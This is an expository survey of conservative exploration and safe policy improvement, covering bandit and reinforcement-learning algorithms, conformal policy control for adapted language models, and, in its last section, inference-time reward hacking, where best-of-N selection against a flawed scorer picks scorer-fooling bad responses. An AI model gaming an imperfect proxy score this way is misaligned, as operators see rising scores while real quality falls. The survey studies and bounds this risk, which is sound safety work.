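When the baseline is reliable, only a constraint on costs keeps failures close to the baseline's level. Suppose the baseline fails once in 1,000 attempts. A constraint on rewards requires a success rate of 0.9 × 99.9%, or about 89.9%, which permits about 101 failures per 1,000 attempts, while a constraint on costs permits 1.1.

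The cost version also makes learning much harder. Each baseline round adds only 0.0001 to the budget, so the learner must play about 10,000 baseline rounds before it can try an action that might fail. The bound on the total number of baseline rounds contains the factor 1/(αy(αy + Δ)), which is at least 9 million because no action can beat this baseline by more than 0.001. Following the baseline loses very little per round, but a learner that does so for millions of rounds learns very little about the other actions.

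### When actions change the situation

A bandit learner can always undo a choice by making a different one next time, but some decisions have lasting effects. Ordering nothing for a warehouse this month saves money but leaves the shelves empty, and returning to the usual ordering rule next month does not bring back the lost sales. A *Markov decision process* describes such problems. Each action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action.

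Because of this, playing the baseline may not add to the budget, as it always does in a bandit. The learner may have reached a state that the baseline would never have entered, where even the baseline does badly for a while. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers four versions of what the constraint should compare.

The simplest approach replaces each action's average reward with the long-run average reward of the policy in use. But a policy may take a long time to reach that average. If a policy earns nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that, its long-run average is 1. A learner that runs it for 100 steps and then switches would be credited with a total reward of 100, despite earning nothing.

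A constraint on the rewards actually received avoids that problem, but nobody can guarantee it, because even the best possible policy might break it through bad luck. Allowing for luck requires extra slack that grows like √t. If the baseline averages 0.50 per step and α is 0.1, the permitted shortfall after 100 steps is 5, while √t is 10. The extra slack shrinks relative to the permitted shortfall over time, so it weakens the constraint most at the start. Du and colleagues can constrain received rewards in bandits because they assume the baseline reliably earns a positive amount. That assumption may not hold when the baseline's rewards depend on random changes of state.

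Averaging over randomness for both the learner and the baseline gives a sensible constraint, but the learner cannot check it. Its own average would be over many complete runs of the learning algorithm, each with different data and different choices, and it has only one run. It could simulate itself in an estimated model of the environment, but small errors in the model would accumulate, making the estimate of total reward less accurate over time.

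Garcelon and colleagues settled on a version of the constraint that takes the policies chosen so far as given. It compares what that sequence of policies would earn on average, if run again from the start, with what the baseline would earn. The learner can check this constraint because it knows which policies it ran and can estimate what each one earns. The constraint can hold only with high probability because the policies depend on earlier random outcomes.

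### CUCRL2 and the assumption of return

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability, which together define a set of plausible environments. It proposes the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any of these environments, then computes the lowest long-run average that policy could have. If this lowest average satisfies the constraint when combined with past results, CUCRL2 runs the policy for a stretch of many steps; otherwise it runs the baseline. Because this check happens before the length of the stretch is known, CUCRL2 limits each stretch to one step more than the previous one.

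The test also has to allow for starting in a bad state. In Garcelon and colleagues' inventory experiment, the baseline averages 0.565 per step, and the starting state can change its total reward by up to 0.651. With α = 0.1, each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the budget. The algorithm therefore needs about 12 baseline steps just to cover the allowance for the starting state.

CUCRL2 assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. Ordinary learning algorithms of this type need only some policy that can get from each state to each other state. The stronger assumption rules out traps and also affects the speed of learning. Suppose one policy leaves a bad state immediately, while another leaves it with probability 0.001 per step. An optimistic learner can base its estimates on the fast exit. CUCRL2 also has to compute the least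 a policy might earn, so its bound depends on the slow exit, which takes 1,000 steps on average. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether any conservative algorithm could avoid this assumption.

The regret bound is still of order √T over T steps, as it is for the unconstrained algorithm. But the number of baseline steps can also grow like √T, whereas in bandits it grows at most logarithmically. In the inventory experiment, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint over 70,000 steps. The unconstrained algorithm broke it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps but converged faster.

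The problem is much easier if the system returns to the same starting state at regular intervals. Each interval, or episode, then resembles one round of a bandit, with the policy's expected total reward for the episode corresponding to the action's reward. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. A bad state can still ruin an episode, but it cannot affect the next one.

### Judging a policy without a model

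CUCRL2 needs estimates for every combination of state and action, which is impractical when the state is, for example, the position and speed of a car. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents COPTIMIST, an algorithm that avoids modelling the environment. It estimates the reward a new policy would get by reweighting episodes that earlier policies produced. If the new policy would have been twice as likely to make the same sequence of choices, the episode counts double. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel out.

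The weights can become extreme in long episodes. If the new policy chooses each recorded action with probability 0.8 and the old one with probability 0.5, the weight is 2.56 after two actions and more than 10²⁰ after a hundred. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias. Its guarantee also requires the policies it considers to overlap enough to keep the weights manageable, so that past episodes contain useful evidence about any new policy.

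Under these assumptions, the constraint holds with high probability and adds only a logarithmic amount of regret. But the proven margins can be too wide to use. In a simulated car problem with α = 0.5, the algorithm needed more than 5,000 episodes to converge with the proven margins, so Daoudi and colleagues capped them at 20. The capped version never broke the constraint in their five runs, but the proof does not cover it.

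For larger problems, they replaced the reweighting with neural networks that predict each policy's total reward, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. In simulated robot tasks, the learner was safe most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate rewards, so the researchers had to tighten the constraint further to make the learner fully conservative. As in the neural experiments of Deb and colleagues, the methods that scale best are the least supported by the proofs.

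### Rewards with no stable average

All the algorithms so far use past rewards to predict future ones. In an *adversarial bandit*, the rewards can follow any sequence. A page that averaged 0.90 over the last thousand visitors may earn nothing from the next, so confidence bounds on its average are useless.

When the baseline earns a known, constant reward, Wu and colleagues use the same test as Du and colleagues. They allow a trial only if the constraint would hold even if the trial earned nothing. This is safe whatever the rewards are. A standard adversarial algorithm chooses the trials at random so that an opponent can't anticipate its choices.

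The opponent does its damage by increasing regret. The safety test stops interfering once αμ₀t exceeds the standard algorithm's regret of about √(Kt), which takes roughly K/(αμ₀)² rounds. For Zonlex, with four new pages and αμ₀ = 0.05, that is 1,600 rounds. The corresponding term for stable averages, K/(αμ₀), is 80. Constants and logarithms make the full bound far larger. For 10,000 visitors and δ = 1/10,000, the added term is about 90 million, although the regret can't exceed 10,000. Wu and colleagues did not know whether hostile rewards make such a large term unavoidable or whether a better algorithm or proof would reduce it.

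### Why seeing every reward makes safety cheap

Some learners see what every action would have earned, as an investor sees the price of every fund. A method called *phased aggression* can keep such a learner's total shortfall against the baseline to about one unit, with almost no other loss in performance.

Suppose an ordinary learning algorithm can fall at most 100 behind the best action. The method gives that algorithm 1% of the weight and the baseline 99%. The ordinary algorithm can lose at most 100 against the baseline, so the mixture loses at most 1. The method also tracks how far the best alternative is ahead of the baseline. Once that lead exceeds 200, the ordinary algorithm must be at least 100 ahead of the baseline, so the mixture has gained at least 1. The method then restarts with a weight of 2%, so it can lose at most 2 in this phase. If the lead exceeds 200 in this phase too,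 the mixture gains at least 2, and the next weight is 4%.

The gains so far always cover all but one unit of what the next phase can lose. After three successful phases, for example, the mixture has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the fourth phase can lose at most 8. If the baseline is worse, the weight reaches 100% after a few doublings, and the learner does nearly as well as if it had never been cautious.

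In a bandit whose baseline always shows the same page, the first phase leaves only 1% of rounds for trying other pages. To estimate a page's overall reward, the learner divides each observed reward by the probability of showing that page. A click on a page shown with 1% probability therefore counts as 100, which makes the estimates very noisy. If a share p of rounds is left for exploration, the ordinary algorithm's regret over n rounds rises from about √n to about √(n/p). Phased aggression starts with p = 1/R, so the regret R has to equal √(nR), which gives R = n, the largest regret possible. This rough calculation agrees with Lattimore's theorem that constant regret against one fixed action forces linear regret against others.

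Müller and colleagues avoid this by using a baseline that shows every page with probability at least q. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) improves Müller and colleagues' regret bound from √n/q to √(n/q), up to logarithmic factors, while keeping the average shortfall against the baseline constant. With a million rounds and q = 0.001, the older bound is a million, which guarantees nothing. The new one is about 32,000, and no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do much better.

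Since the probabilities must add up to 1, q is at most 1 divided by the number of actions. The bound therefore gets worse as the number of actions grows, even if the baseline gives them all equal probability.

### When feedback arrives late

A doctor may treat many more patients before learning how the first one fared. If the treatment is harmful, the losses build up unseen. Late results also interfere with phased aggression, because the learner may wrongly conclude from incomplete results that the baseline is falling behind. It would then take a larger risk without the gain that was supposed to cover it.

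Prudent-Banker requires a larger estimated lead before it raises the weight. The extra lead depends on the total delay D, the sum of the waiting times of all results. If 100 results are missing at once, their delays must be at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 rounds, for a total of at least 5,050. A total delay of 5,050 therefore means that at most 100 results can be missing at any time, and in general the number is at most about √(2D). Each missing result could change the estimated lead by up to 2/q, so with D = 5,050 and q = 0.01 the algorithm adds 20,000 to the lead it requires.

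The learner starts without the value of D and uses a low estimate. When the delays exceed that estimate, it sets a new one at twice the observed total and restarts with a low weight. Hu and colleagues proved that the regret is of order (√n + √D)/√q, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible for a learner with such a guarantee. They also proved that the average shortfall against the baseline grows at most logarithmically with D. For a million rounds with q = 0.01, delaying every result by 100 rounds raises the regret bound from about 10,000 to 110,000.

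These results hold for any pattern of rewards and delays that does not depend on what the learner does, so they do not cover an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices. They limit the shortfall only on average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can do worse. Wu and colleagues' test is safe in every run, but it requires a baseline with a constant reward.

Hu and colleagues tested Prudent-Banker on 100 actions over 50,000 rounds, with rewards that changed 500 times. The gap to the baseline stayed small with and without delays, and the algorithm often beat the baseline. With delays, it repeatedly returned to a low weight as its estimates of the total delay proved too low. The baseline chose the best fixed action about 90% of the time, which the researchers could arrange only because they knew all the rewards in advance. This made the baseline hard to beat, so the experiment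 is a better test of safety than of how quickly the algorithm can move away from a poor baseline.

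## How far may a new policy depart from the safe one?

The algorithms described so far learn about a new action mainly by trying it. An operator with a long record of the baseline's choices and their outcomes may be able to learn something beforehand. Because the new policy is the operator's own, the operator can also work out how often it would make the same choices as the baseline. Combining this with the record is sometimes enough to estimate how the new policy would perform before it handles any cases.

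### Reweighting the baseline's record

Suppose a language model answers a certain question with one of three responses, and only the third is harmful. The baseline policy gives these responses with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the adapted policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Switching to the adapted policy would raise the rate of harmful responses from 5% to 50%. The operator has 1,000 responses from the baseline, of which about 50 are labelled harmful.

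COPTIMIST reweights past episodes using a form of *importance weighting*. Each recorded response counts in proportion to its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the response is under the adapted policy than under the baseline. The third response has a ratio of 0.50/0.05 = 10, so the 50 harmful records count as 500. Dividing by 1,000 gives 50%, which is correct even though the adapted policy has never run.

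The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for any one set of records. With only 20 records, there is a 36% chance that none is harmful, which makes the estimate zero. One harmful record gives an estimate of 50%, two give 100%, and three give an impossible 150%. To be as precise as a direct trial of the adapted policy, the estimate needs 19 times as many records. If the baseline gave the harmful response once in 10,000 times, a set of 1,000 records would usually not contain it.

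Long sequences of decisions make this much worse, as they do for COPTIMIST. If the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy picks the first 80% of the time, a typical 100-step record has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average weight must still be 1, so a few extremely rare sequences account for almost all of it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the amount of data needed to improve safely in this way grows exponentially with the number of steps.

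When a few rare records carry most of the weight, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally much too high. An estimate that is too low is cautious when it measures reward but dangerous when it measures harm. The operator can instead estimate the share of harmless responses, so that an estimate that is too low overstates the harm. Suppose 20 records contain the first response fifteen times, the second five times and the third, which is harmful, never. The two harmless responses have ratios of about 0.29 and 1.2, so their weighted total is 10.3 out of 20, or 51%. The remaining 49% of the adapted policy's behaviour is unaccounted for, which is a useful warning even though the harmful response never appeared.

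### Testing a policy before using it

An operator who wants a guarantee needs a confidence bound on the reweighted estimate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower bound on a policy's performance from data collected under other policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses such bounds to choose a new policy. The operator sets a performance floor, such as the baseline's average, and an error probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is at most δ.

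Testing many policies on the same data would defeat this guarantee. If twenty bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate's lower bound is below the floor, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the operator keeps the baseline.

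To see how much data the test needs, suppose only the third response is useful, and it earns a reward of 1. The baseline then averages 0.05 and the adapted policy 0.50. With 1,000 test records and δ = 0.05, the strictest of the paper's bounds is roughly 0.2, so the adapted policy passes easily. With 100 records, the margin of error is larger than 1, so the policy fails even though its average reward is ten times the baseline's.

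That bound relies on no false assumptions, but it is very cautious. In a simulation with a skewed distribution like that of reweighted rewards, a 95% bound of this kind was never wrong in 100,000 trials at any sample size, while a bound based on resampling the data was wrong about 5% of the time, the intended rate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use the resampling bound "semi-safe" because its error rate can exceed δ for some distributions.

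The guarantee also weakens with repetition. The original paper said the probability of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds of improvement was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5%, the probability over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, limits a new policy action by action instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. It counts how often each action appears in each situation in the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

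Suppose 100 records contain three responses 70, 25 and 5 times, and the threshold is 20. The third response falls below the threshold, so it keeps its probability of 0.05. If the second has a higher average reward than the first, the new policy gives it the remaining 0.95. SPIBB allows this large change where data are plentiful, while the harmful third response stays as rare as before. A variant also lets the policy reduce the probability of a response that has few records and looks bad. Laroche and colleagues could not prove this variant safe, but in their experiments it was even safer than the proven one.

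The proof requires very large thresholds. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. Their formula, which covers the simpler case in which every move meets the threshold, requires about 8 million records of each move on each square to keep the shortfall below 0.1 with 95% confidence. This assumes that total rewards lie between −1 and 1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, used a threshold of only 10 for SPIBB in its experiments.

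Counting also works poorly when situations rarely repeat. A language model may never give the same long response twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one, and SPIBB would copy the baseline. For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues use approximate counts that treat similar situations alike, but the result then depends on how similarity is measured. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model of the environment to decide when to return to a cautious policy.

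### Capping the likelihood ratio

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with an adapted policy that may be unsafe and limit how far it can depart from the baseline. They choose a cap, β, and give each response a probability proportional to

min(adapted probability, β × baseline probability).

With β = 2 in the three-response example, the cap leaves the first two probabilities at 0.20 and 0.30 and lowers the third from 0.50 to 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The chance of harm is therefore about 17%, compared with 5% under the safe policy and 50% without the cap.

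| β | First response | Second response | Third response (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or less (baseline) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 or more (adapted) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The cap applies before the division, so the final ratio can exceed β. With β = 2, the harmful response ends up 3.3 times as likely as under the baseline, and with β = 1 it is still twice as likely.

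The capped policy can also be riskier than both policies it combines. Suppose the second response is the harmful one, so the baseline's risk is 25% and the adapted policy's is 30%. At β = 2, the risk is 50%, because part of the probability removed from the third response goes to the second. As β rises from its lowest value, the risk climbs from 25% to 54% and then falls to 30%, so an operator can't assume that a lower cap is safer.

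To produce a response from the capped policy, the system can sample a draft from the adapted policy and keep it with probability β divided by the draft's likelihood ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. With β = 2 in the example, the system keeps one in five drafts of the harmful response and every draft of the others. It keeps 60% of drafts overall, so it needs about 1.7 drafts per answer. Neither this procedure nor a change in the risk limit requires retraining.

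This can become impractical for long responses. If the adapted policy makes each of a response's 200 tokens 10% more likely than the baseline does, the whole response is about 190 million times as likely under the adapted policy. With β = 2, the system would keep such a draft about once in 95 million attempts. Drawing from the baseline instead helps when β is small, but is slow if the baseline rarely produces responses that the adapted policy favours. Either way, the system needs the probability of a whole response under both policies, which a paid interface may not provide.

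### Choosing the cap from the baseline's record

Prinster and colleagues choose β with a version of *conformal risk control*, which sets an adjustable threshold to keep expected harm below a limit. Suppose an operator can adjust how strictly a filter screens a model's responses, and has 99 labelled examples, the *calibration data*. The method adds an imaginary hundredth example with the worst possible harm. If the risk limit, ρ, is 5%, the filter may let through at most five harmful responses out of the 100. The imaginary example counts as one of them, so the operator needs a setting that lets through at most four harmful responses from the real examples.

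The method relies on the next case being like the calibration data. If all 100 cases come from the same source in no particular order, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected harm in the new case is the average harm over all 100. The imaginary example takes the place of the new case because the operator hasn't seen it yet.

Two changes adapt the method to a capped policy. The calibration data come from the baseline, so the algorithm weights each record by how much likelier the response is under the capped policy. It then adds an imaginary response with the greatest possible harm and the largest weight that any response could have. The pessimistic estimate of risk is

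(weighted harm in the records + largest weight × greatest harm) / (total weight of the records + largest weight).

Suppose 100 records match the baseline's probabilities exactly. At β = 2, the five harmful ones weigh 3.33 each, or 16.7 in total. The imaginary response adds another 3.33. Dividing the resulting 20 by the total weight of 103.3 gives an estimated risk of 19.4%, compared with a true risk of 16.7%, so the cap would pass if ρ were 20%.

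The second change is to the search, because ordinary conformal risk control assumes that stricter settings never increase harm, whereas a stricter cap can increase it. The algorithm starts with the lowest β, which reproduces the baseline, and raises it until the estimate first exceeds ρ. It then keeps the last value that passed, even if a much higher one would also pass. In the example where the second response is harmful, a limit of 35% would stop the search at a β of about 0.48 or lower, although the fully adapted policy has a risk of only 30%.

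With more data, the new policy can depart further from the safe one. With the third response harmful and ρ = 20%, the algorithm would choose a β of about 1.25 after 20 typical records, 2.08 after 100 and 2.45 after 1,000. The true risks would be 11%, 17% and just under 20%. These records take the place of the budget that a conservative bandit builds up by playing the baseline. Prinster and colleagues can promise safe exploration from the start of deployment because the baseline has already produced the records.

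If the limit ρ is close to the baseline's own risk, the algorithm needs many records before it can change anything. With a baseline risk of 5% and ρ = 6%, even the baseline fails the pessimistic test until there are 94 typical records. With ρ = 5%, the baseline would fail at any number of typical records, and the operator would have to keep it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Starting from the safe end is not quite enough to control the risk. Prinster and colleagues show why with an example of ordinary calibration involving three cases. With a limit of 0.10, no case in the example has a loss above 0.15. But whichever two cases are used for calibration, the algorithm chooses a setting at which the third has a loss of exactly 0.15, so the expected loss is one and a half times the limit. This happens because the chosen setting depends too much on which cases are in the calibration data.

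The theorem accounts for this with a stability term:

expected harm ≤ ρ + max(ρ, B − ρ) × ε.

B is the greatest possible harm in a single case, and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. If B is 1, ρ is 0.20 and ε is 0.05, the theorem limits expected harm to 24%. If ρ is 0.01 instead, the limit is about 6%, six times what the operator asked for. The guarantee is therefore least informative when the operator wants harm to be rare, unless β is very stable.

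Large calibration sets make β more stable. In the three-response example with ρ = 20%, replacing one harmful record out of 100 with a harmless one raises β from 2.08 to 2.51, about 21%. With 1,000 records, a similar swap raises it by about 2%. Even if every swap in the larger set had that large an effect, the stability term would add less than 2 percentage points. Operators who know how sensitive the policy is to β can also compensate by aiming for a lower risk. The likelihood cap limits this sensitivity, because a 1% change in β changes the probability of any response by at most about 1%.

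The theorem makes no assumptions about how the adapted policy was trained or what makes a response harmful. It requires that the baseline's true risk be at most ρ and that any response possible under one policy be possible under the other. It limits only harm, so the capped policy may earn less reward than the baseline. Harm may also rise to ρ.

The expected harm in the theorem is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over responses. About 12% of the time, the baseline gives two or fewer harmful responses in 100. If it gives two, the algorithm chooses a β of about 4.2, and the true risk is 30%, well above the limit of 20%. Averaged over all calibration sets, the risk is about 19%. Thomas and colleagues' test instead limits the probability of accepting a policy that is too risky. It is stricter, but it can only accept or reject the candidate, whereas Prinster and colleagues'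 method can use a weakened version of a policy that would fail the test.

### Exact weights and practical ones

The theorem also assumes exact weights. As long as all the records come from the baseline, each weight is the likelihood ratio between the capped policy and the baseline. After the first update, the records also include responses from earlier capped policies, each of which depended on the data before it. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, which is about 10¹⁵⁸ orders for 100 records.

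Prinster and colleagues therefore treat all past responses as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also replace the largest possible weight with the largest weight in a sample, which may be too small if the sample misses an unusual response. Finally, they estimate the total by which the algorithm divides the capped probabilities. The theorem does not cover these three approximations, so the case for the practical version rests partly on experiments.

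In later rounds, the operator may also cap the new policy relative to the previous capped policy instead of the original baseline. Departures can then accumulate. For example, ten successive doublings multiply a probability by 1,024. The cap no longer keeps the policy near its starting point, so the operator depends on each new calibration to keep the risk down.

### Experiments

The first experiment used 4,851 medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already answered. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. The task was to remove claims below a confidence threshold, chosen to limit the average share of false claims among those kept. This share can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. For example, if an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, removing three true claims raises the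 false share from 20% to 29%.

Prinster and colleagues tested 20 limits on the average share of false claims, ranging from 0.5% to 10%, with 25 random splits of the data for each. Their method met every limit and retained at least as many true claims as the two existing methods they compared it with, and often many more. However, the filter only removed parts of fixed responses, so the experiment tested the new calibration method without likelihood weights or an adapting policy. The method also controlled only the errors that GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled as errors.

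The policy did change in the second experiment. A statistical model chose which records to learn from next, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The three datasets had 1,503 records on aircraft wings, 8,192 on a robot arm and 33,005 on medical spending. The researchers made unusual records likely to count as infeasible, so favouring uncertain records pushed the model towards infeasible choices. With a limit of 20%, their method controlled the rate of infeasible choices while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without the constraint.

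Each of these short runs began with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. With ten calibration records of equal weight, the imaginary worst case alone adds 9% to the risk estimate. A 5% limit would therefore have kept the model on the baseline at first, even if every record had been feasible.

The third experiment is the closest to an adapting language model. A model with 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards, wrote sequences of 32 tokens in an artificial version of protein design. A sequence scored well if it contained certain patterns, and was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. The baseline was trained on about 100,000 sequences produced by an evolutionary search. The researchers then trained the model further for 20 rounds on comparisons between better and worse sequences.

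Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences soon exceeded 80%. With a cap, the share stayed close to it while scores continued to improve. Caps above 60% led to slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% cap may be useful when a failure only wastes an attempt, but few operators would accept one for harmful answers. The experiment also had an exact rule for infeasibility, and its sequences were much shorter than ordinary chatbot responses.

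Prinster and colleagues also compared their method with a standard algorithm that predicts which choices are infeasible and tries to avoid them. The limit on violations was 40%, and the standard algorithm exceeded it at all three settings they tried. Adding the cap kept violations well below the limit, with similar or slightly better rewards. The task had only two dimensions, and the researchers had deliberately placed the baseline mostly inside the feasible region.

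### An average over contexts

The guarantee covers the average risk across all contexts in which the policy acts. Suppose 90% of users ask ordinary questions and receive harmful answers 1% of the time, while 10% ask about medication and receive harmful answers 40% of the time. The overall risk is 4.9%, so the system meets a limit of 5%. Prinster and colleagues consider an average suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about whether a particular response is safe for a particular person.

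An operator could set a separate limit for each kind of question, but would then need enough calibration data for each. Even if the baseline never caused harm, each kind would need at least 19 records to pass a 5% limit, because the imaginary harmful response must make up no more than one case in twenty. With 50 kinds of question, that is at least 950 records. This method cannot provide a guarantee for every individual prompt, since most prompts have no earlier records of their own.

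The average also depends on a stable mix of contexts. If medication questions grew from 10% to 20%, the overall risk would rise from 4.9% to 8.8% even with the same policy. Likelihood ratios can't correct for this, because they compare only how likely two policies are to give a response to the same prompt. The operator would have to recalibrate or accept excess risk. Prinster and colleagues suggest statistical monitoring to detect such shifts.

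The new policy can itself change the prompts it receives. If an adapted model gives more detailed medical answers, users may bring it more medical questions, and in a long conversation each response affects the next prompt. The baseline's record would then come from a different mix of prompts than the new policy receives.

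## Can inference-time methods make a language model worse?

An adapted policy can perform worse than its baseline even when the mix of prompts stays the same. Most inference-time methods follow a *proxy score*, an automatic score that stands in for the quality the operator wants and is sometimes wrong. The simplest example is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. It can return only responses that the baseline could have given, but it can return rare ones much more often.

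### How far best-of-N departs from the baseline

Best-of-N sampling can make no response more than N times as likely as it is under the baseline, because each of the N draws has only the baseline's chance of producing it. The average departure from the baseline is much smaller. Suppose we rank the baseline's responses by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N draws has probability density N × u^(N−1) at rank u, a formula that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

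This density is also the likelihood ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the adapted policy's responses gives the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one policy is from another:

log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because log u averages −1/N. If several responses can share a score, the formula is an upper limit. It gives 0.64 for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000, so the distance grows slowly. But it is the same whether the scorer prefers good responses or bad ones.

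Suppose 1% of the baseline's responses are bad but wrongly receive the top score of 1, 30% are good and score 0.99, and 69% are poor and score 0. Best-of-100 returns one of the bad responses that score 1 whenever the 100 draws include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| N | Fooling response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 1% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 73% |
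| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 120 | 70% | just under 30% |
| 500 | 99% | under 1% |

Selection helps a great deal at first, because the scorer distinguishes good responses from poor ones. The share of good responses peaks at N = 10 and drops below the baseline's at N = 120. The average proxy score rises throughout, so an operator who watches only the score would see steady improvement.

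### When more samples reduce quality

Khalaf and colleagues call this rise and fall *inference-time reward hacking*. They distinguish it from three other patterns, in which quality keeps improving with N, declines from the start, or declines and then improves. If quality declines from the start, the best choice is the baseline without any selection.

According to their theorem, quality has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem is worded to cover any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition, such as quality changing direction at most once as the score rises. If the top-scoring 0.001% of responses in the example were good, the share of good responses would climb to 88%, fall to about 1% and then rise towards 100% as N grew. A search that assumes a single peak could then stop at the wrong N.

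Huang, Block and colleagues studied how large the loss can become in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). They measure the scorer's error, ε, as the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality over the baseline's own responses to a prompt. In the example, if good responses are worth 1 and all others 0, ε is about 0.1, since the scorer is off by 1 on 1% of responses. The average error on the responses that best-of-N selects can be as large as √N × ε.

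This limits how far best-of-N can fall below the baseline. The baseline's average score is within ε of its true quality, and the selected responses' average score is within √N × ε of theirs. Since selection can't lower the average score, the shortfall is at most (1 + √N) × ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.03 for N = 4 and 0.11 for N = 100. With ε = 0.1 and N = 100, the limit is 1.1, which provides no guarantee because the full range of quality is only 1.

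Huang and colleagues also compare best-of-N with better policies than the baseline. Their results depend on *coverage*, C, the average likelihood ratio of the better policy's responses relative to the baseline. If 30% of the baseline's responses are good, a policy that gives only those has C = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If one in 1,000 is good, C is 1,000. (A higher C means that the baseline covers good responses less well.) When N is at least of order C, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most about

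C/N + √N × ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as N grows because the draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the scorer overrates. The two terms are equal when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 48 for C = 3.3 and ε = 0.01.

The growing term describes a loss that can actually occur. For every ε up to 1/4 and every N above a constant, Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which coverage is good and best-of-N still loses about √N × ε. The scorer in each problem is accurate on average, but its errors fall on responses that the baseline rarely gives. The problem can be different for each N, so the theorem does not imply that every imperfect scorer eventually makes a model worse. Quality falls only if the scorer ranks some rare bad responses above the good ones and N is large enough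 that the bad ones are likely to be sampled.

### Measured losses and gains

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. The table shows how much best-of-8,192 changed the model's accuracy with each of four scorers.

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
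| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The researchers did not tune N, yet best-of-N made the model worse only with the smallest scorer. The loss was clear on GSM8K, but on MMLU it barely exceeded its margin of error. With the two largest scorers, the model stayed well above its baseline even with thousands of samples.

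*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used the same small scorer with another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Both drops are measured from the best N, so they do not by themselves show that the model fell below its baseline, but they do show how much accuracy an operator can lose by assuming that more samples are better.

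An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-N to a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They scored the candidate movements with a simulator into which they had deliberately introduced errors. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the figures at N = 75 were 49.8% and 4.5%.

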